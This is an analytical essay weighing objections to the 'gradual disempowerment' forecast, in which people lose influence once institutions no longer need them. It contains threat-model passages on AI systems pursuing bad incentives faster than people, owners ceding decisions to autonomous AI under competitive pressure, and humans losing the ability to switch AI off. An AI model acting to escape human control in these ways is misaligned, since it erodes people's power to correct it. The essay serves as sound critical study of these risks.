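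But these supports may themselves weaken when institutions stop needing people. A law protects someone only if police and judges apply it, and a savings account is only useful if the state enforces property rights. If the supports keep a share k of their strength, people end up at

10 + 15k

People stay at or above 20 only if k is at least two-thirds. If the supports keep half their strength, people end up at 17.5. Today's score doesn't appear in the formula, so on these assumptions, choosing 70 or 40 for it doesn't affect whether people fall below the floor. That depends on how much protection they would have without being needed.

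### A baseline that is too high

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged the baseline in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" If people never controlled their institutions, AI can't take that control away from them.

Another critic argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume sound institutions and a public that understands its situation, and treat the decay of both as a later effect of AI. The critic thinks the decay came first and will speed up dependence on AI. The evidence includes a rise in the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and Gilens and Page's finding that average citizens have little influence on policy. That finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because average and affluent Americans want such similar policies that it is hard to tell whose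 wishes the government follows. Literacy is also an indirect measure of institutions, since reading can get worse while hospitals improve.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that institutions can serve people poorly, but still endorses the forecast of gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that our systems are often terrible at satisfying people's preferences, and succeed because there is so much surplus that even a terrible job is good enough. He points to the many dictatorships that went badly wrong even though they relied on people. He replies to Cowen that no single group was ever in control, but that people's decisions, though weighted very unequally, have still been the main influence on events because power has required human cooperation. These views are consistent, since his argument depends only on institutions serving people well enough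 now and serving them worse without human participation.

A low baseline can even make the forecast worse, because Kulveit and colleagues also claim that AI would follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Tobacco companies, one of their examples, spent decades using their money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI system with the same goal might find persuadable officials and smokers faster. If AI made the gap between today's score and 100 a third larger, the trusting reader's score would drop 10 points, from 70 to 60, and the sceptic's would drop 20 points, from 40 to 20, which is the floor.

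The objection is a bigger problem for the proposed remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Existing governments would have to adopt and enforce these measures, so the remedies need institutions that already work fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps because countries and companies would gain by evading them. If the sceptic is right, many governments might never adopt them.

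The same problem affects a more optimistic argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that people could deal with disempowerment as it emerges, because it would unfold slowly enough for them to understand it, AI could help, and everybody would have a very strong incentive to act if everybody were losing power. But Olson showed that a shared incentive often isn't enough to make a large group act, and American states take many years to bring their laws into line with public opinion. Waiting is therefore a reasonable plan only for someone who thinks today's institutions already serve people fairly well.

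### Credit that belongs to other causes

Western states have needed their people for the last two or three centuries, but over the same period they have also had courts, rival parties, churches, charities and growing wealth. Duvenaud thinks these states treat people as well as they do mainly because they need them. If the other causes also contributed much, people would be treated better than he expects after AI replaced them. This objection matters more than the dispute about how well institutions serve people today because it could raise the estimate of how well they would serve people after that change.

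Institutions don't serve people only because they need them. American women and Black southerners were as useful before they could vote as afterwards, but public spending began to shift toward them once they had the vote. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this because they count voting as a separate channel, but it doesn't fit the word "only" in their summary. Those governments still needed their citizens, though, so these cases don't show how much votes would help people whom governments didn't need.

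Norms also seem to be part of why institutions serve people, since rich countries spend heavily on people who will never work again. But these countries still need most of the voters and taxpayers who support those people, so this spending doesn't show how a state would treat its people if it needed hardly any of them.

Cowen argues that competition protects people. He points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a whole society united against her, with or without AI. But societies hardly ever unite this way, except against extreme criminals, because people and firms don't collude enough to exploit lone individuals. He expects the same of AI systems, since Chinese and American systems are unlikely to work together. He therefore thinks "checks and balances forever" is much more likely than disempowerment.

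This is a good explanation of why individuals are safe now, but it doesn't cover people who have nothing to offer. In the farm example, the tenant did well only if several landlords wanted tenants. If no landlord wants one, it makes no difference whether they collude. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about monkeys, which get nothing from the checks and balances between humans. He adds that the forecast doesn't require AI systems to collude against people. He thinks owners will have to let their AI systems act on their own, because those who approve every decision will lose to those who don't. This is his main disagreement with Cowen, who expects people to keep owning much of the AI. If owners kept control of their AI systems, rivalry between them could still benefit ordinary people, for example if politicians competed for their votes.

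Competition between states could also start to harm people. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud credits this competition with spreading democracy, because states needed educated workers and soldiers. If machines do the fighting and producing, competition would instead favor governments that spend less on their citizens. On the imaginary scale, competition between institutions added 4 points for people, but in this case it would subtract points.

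Wealth may be the most durable of the four supports. If AI made the economy ten times larger, people who received only 5% of total income would still have half of today's total. Duvenaud accepts that people might keep such a small share forever, and that most of them may live in luxury for a long period while the machine economy grows. He expects trouble once the machine economy is large enough to compete with people for land or energy. He also doubts that ownership is enough protection. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

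That comparison is less gloomy than Duvenaud intends. By his own account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. Their case is stronger evidence that owners can lose their influence than that they lose their livelihood.

Kulveit and colleagues separate these two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may stay rich while they lose their influence over the economy and the state. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. Their example of the relative kind is Indigenous cultures in North America, where artists have better tools and reach wider audiences than ever, while the cultures themselves are marginal within modern states. A scale that records only what people receive would miss this loss. So wealth could answer the fear that people will starve, but not the objection that others would decide how they live.

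Other causes therefore deserve some of the credit, probably enough to reject the claim that institutions serve people only because they need them. It is harder to tell whether being needed still deserves most of the credit, because no country has had wealth, law and elections without also needing most of its people. Oil states come closest, but they still need soldiers, officials and some of their citizens' loyalty.

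### Old drift and new drift

Michels described entrenched party leaders more than a century ago, and lobbyists and monopolies are older still. One objector in an online discussion pointed out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already can't make sure the government shuts down a particular data centre. The objector concluded that AI had little to do with companies ignoring laws or with power being concentrated in a few hands, since both happened long before AI. Another participant answered that a large majority who cared a lot could probably get a law passed. This participant argued that the cases where even large majorities fail show that some people have more power than others, not that people as a whole have lost power.

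Duvenaud and his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* don't all agree about how new the danger is. In a reply in the same discussion, someone who appears to be one of them, David Krueger, leans towards seeing it as a continuation of old trends. He includes in these trends older technologies that process information and predict people's behaviour, such as algorithmic trading and marketing, because they already help turn money into influence. He contrasts this with Duvenaud's view that things change once people become redundant.

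These views lead to different predictions. If disempowerment continues an old trend, researchers should be able to measure some of it now, for example by checking whether government policy has followed advertising and lobbying money more closely each decade. If redundancy is a break from that trend, the figures could look healthy until employers stop needing most workers, and studies of the past would give little warning. A slow decline can also be followed by a sudden one, so anyone who extrapolates from past drift is assuming that there won't be a break.

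People could lose their ability to reverse the drift, which may be new. Printers could vote out their union's officers, and Australia's government ended Robodebt after a court case. Mowshowitz argues that our systems constantly fail people, and that they work at all because people eventually notice and replace them. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how people could become unable to do this even if every AI system obeyed an order to shut down. A company that ever switched off its AI might lose to rivals that never did, so its owners couldn't use that power without risking the company. Owners could avoid this by all switching off together, but each would do best by letting the others go first. The mechanism is plausible, but owners in a similar position have sometimes reached agreements or accepted regulation, so the loss of control needn't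 be permanent.

Earlier institutional drift also met resistance, which Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise as AI takes their jobs, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–12 and as film and television writers did when they went on strike in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger welfare states and labour rights, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

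Jedlička's criticism concerns the path to disempowerment and does not dispute the baseline. On the imaginary scale, he doubts that institutions would slide smoothly from 40 to 10, because people would resist. His examples support this only partly. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, so their kind of resistance would weaken as AI became able to write scripts.

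His best argument avoids this problem. He proposes that people's expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sharp change in society, a "social singularity", before such AI exists. People would then act while employers and governments still needed them. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

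Duvenaud expects protest, but he thinks it would make things worse. He argues that governments can tolerate demonstrators who block roads because most people have jobs and can't protest all day. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, governments would have to restrict protest or collapse. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would need them at work. This prediction is as speculative as Jedlička's forecast. Mass unemployment has brought down some governments and led others to create welfare programmes.

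### Room for improvement

If today's institutions score only 40 out of 100, AI could raise the score by up to 60 points. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient public services. According to Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud also thinks machine advisers could help politicians represent voters better, at least in the short run. Davidson goes further and makes a case for replacing flawed officials with well-aligned AI.

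How much AI could add depends on why institutions fall short. Suppose it halves the points that people lose to incompetence and neglect, but increases by half the points they lose to bad incentives, because it pursues them more effectively. For institutions that score 40 today, the result depends on how the missing 60 points divide:

| Points lost to bad incentives | Points lost to incompetence and neglect | Score after AI |
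|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 |

Both kinds of loss are common. Italian public offices seem to have overpaid for supplies mostly through bad management, so an AI system that compared prices could help them. Social media companies profit from hours that users wish they had spent on something else, and better software would probably increase those hours. Nobody has worked out which kind is larger across all institutions, and the answer surely varies between them. So a low baseline doesn't by itself show whether AI would help or harm.

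The table also assumes that the people in charge want the same things after automation as before. At first this may be roughly true, because they would still need workers, taxpayers and voters. A benefits office could answer its letters the same day, and fewer teachers would be missing from class. People would lose leverage later, as fewer of them had work they could refuse to do.

This order of events is a reason to doubt that people will resist in time. Jedlička's protesters react to lost jobs, surveillance and unfairness. If most people got better services and a comfortable income first, fewer of them would have a reason to protest while they still had some power. That would be the best time to secure legal rights to a share of the new wealth, but those rights would also seem least urgent then.
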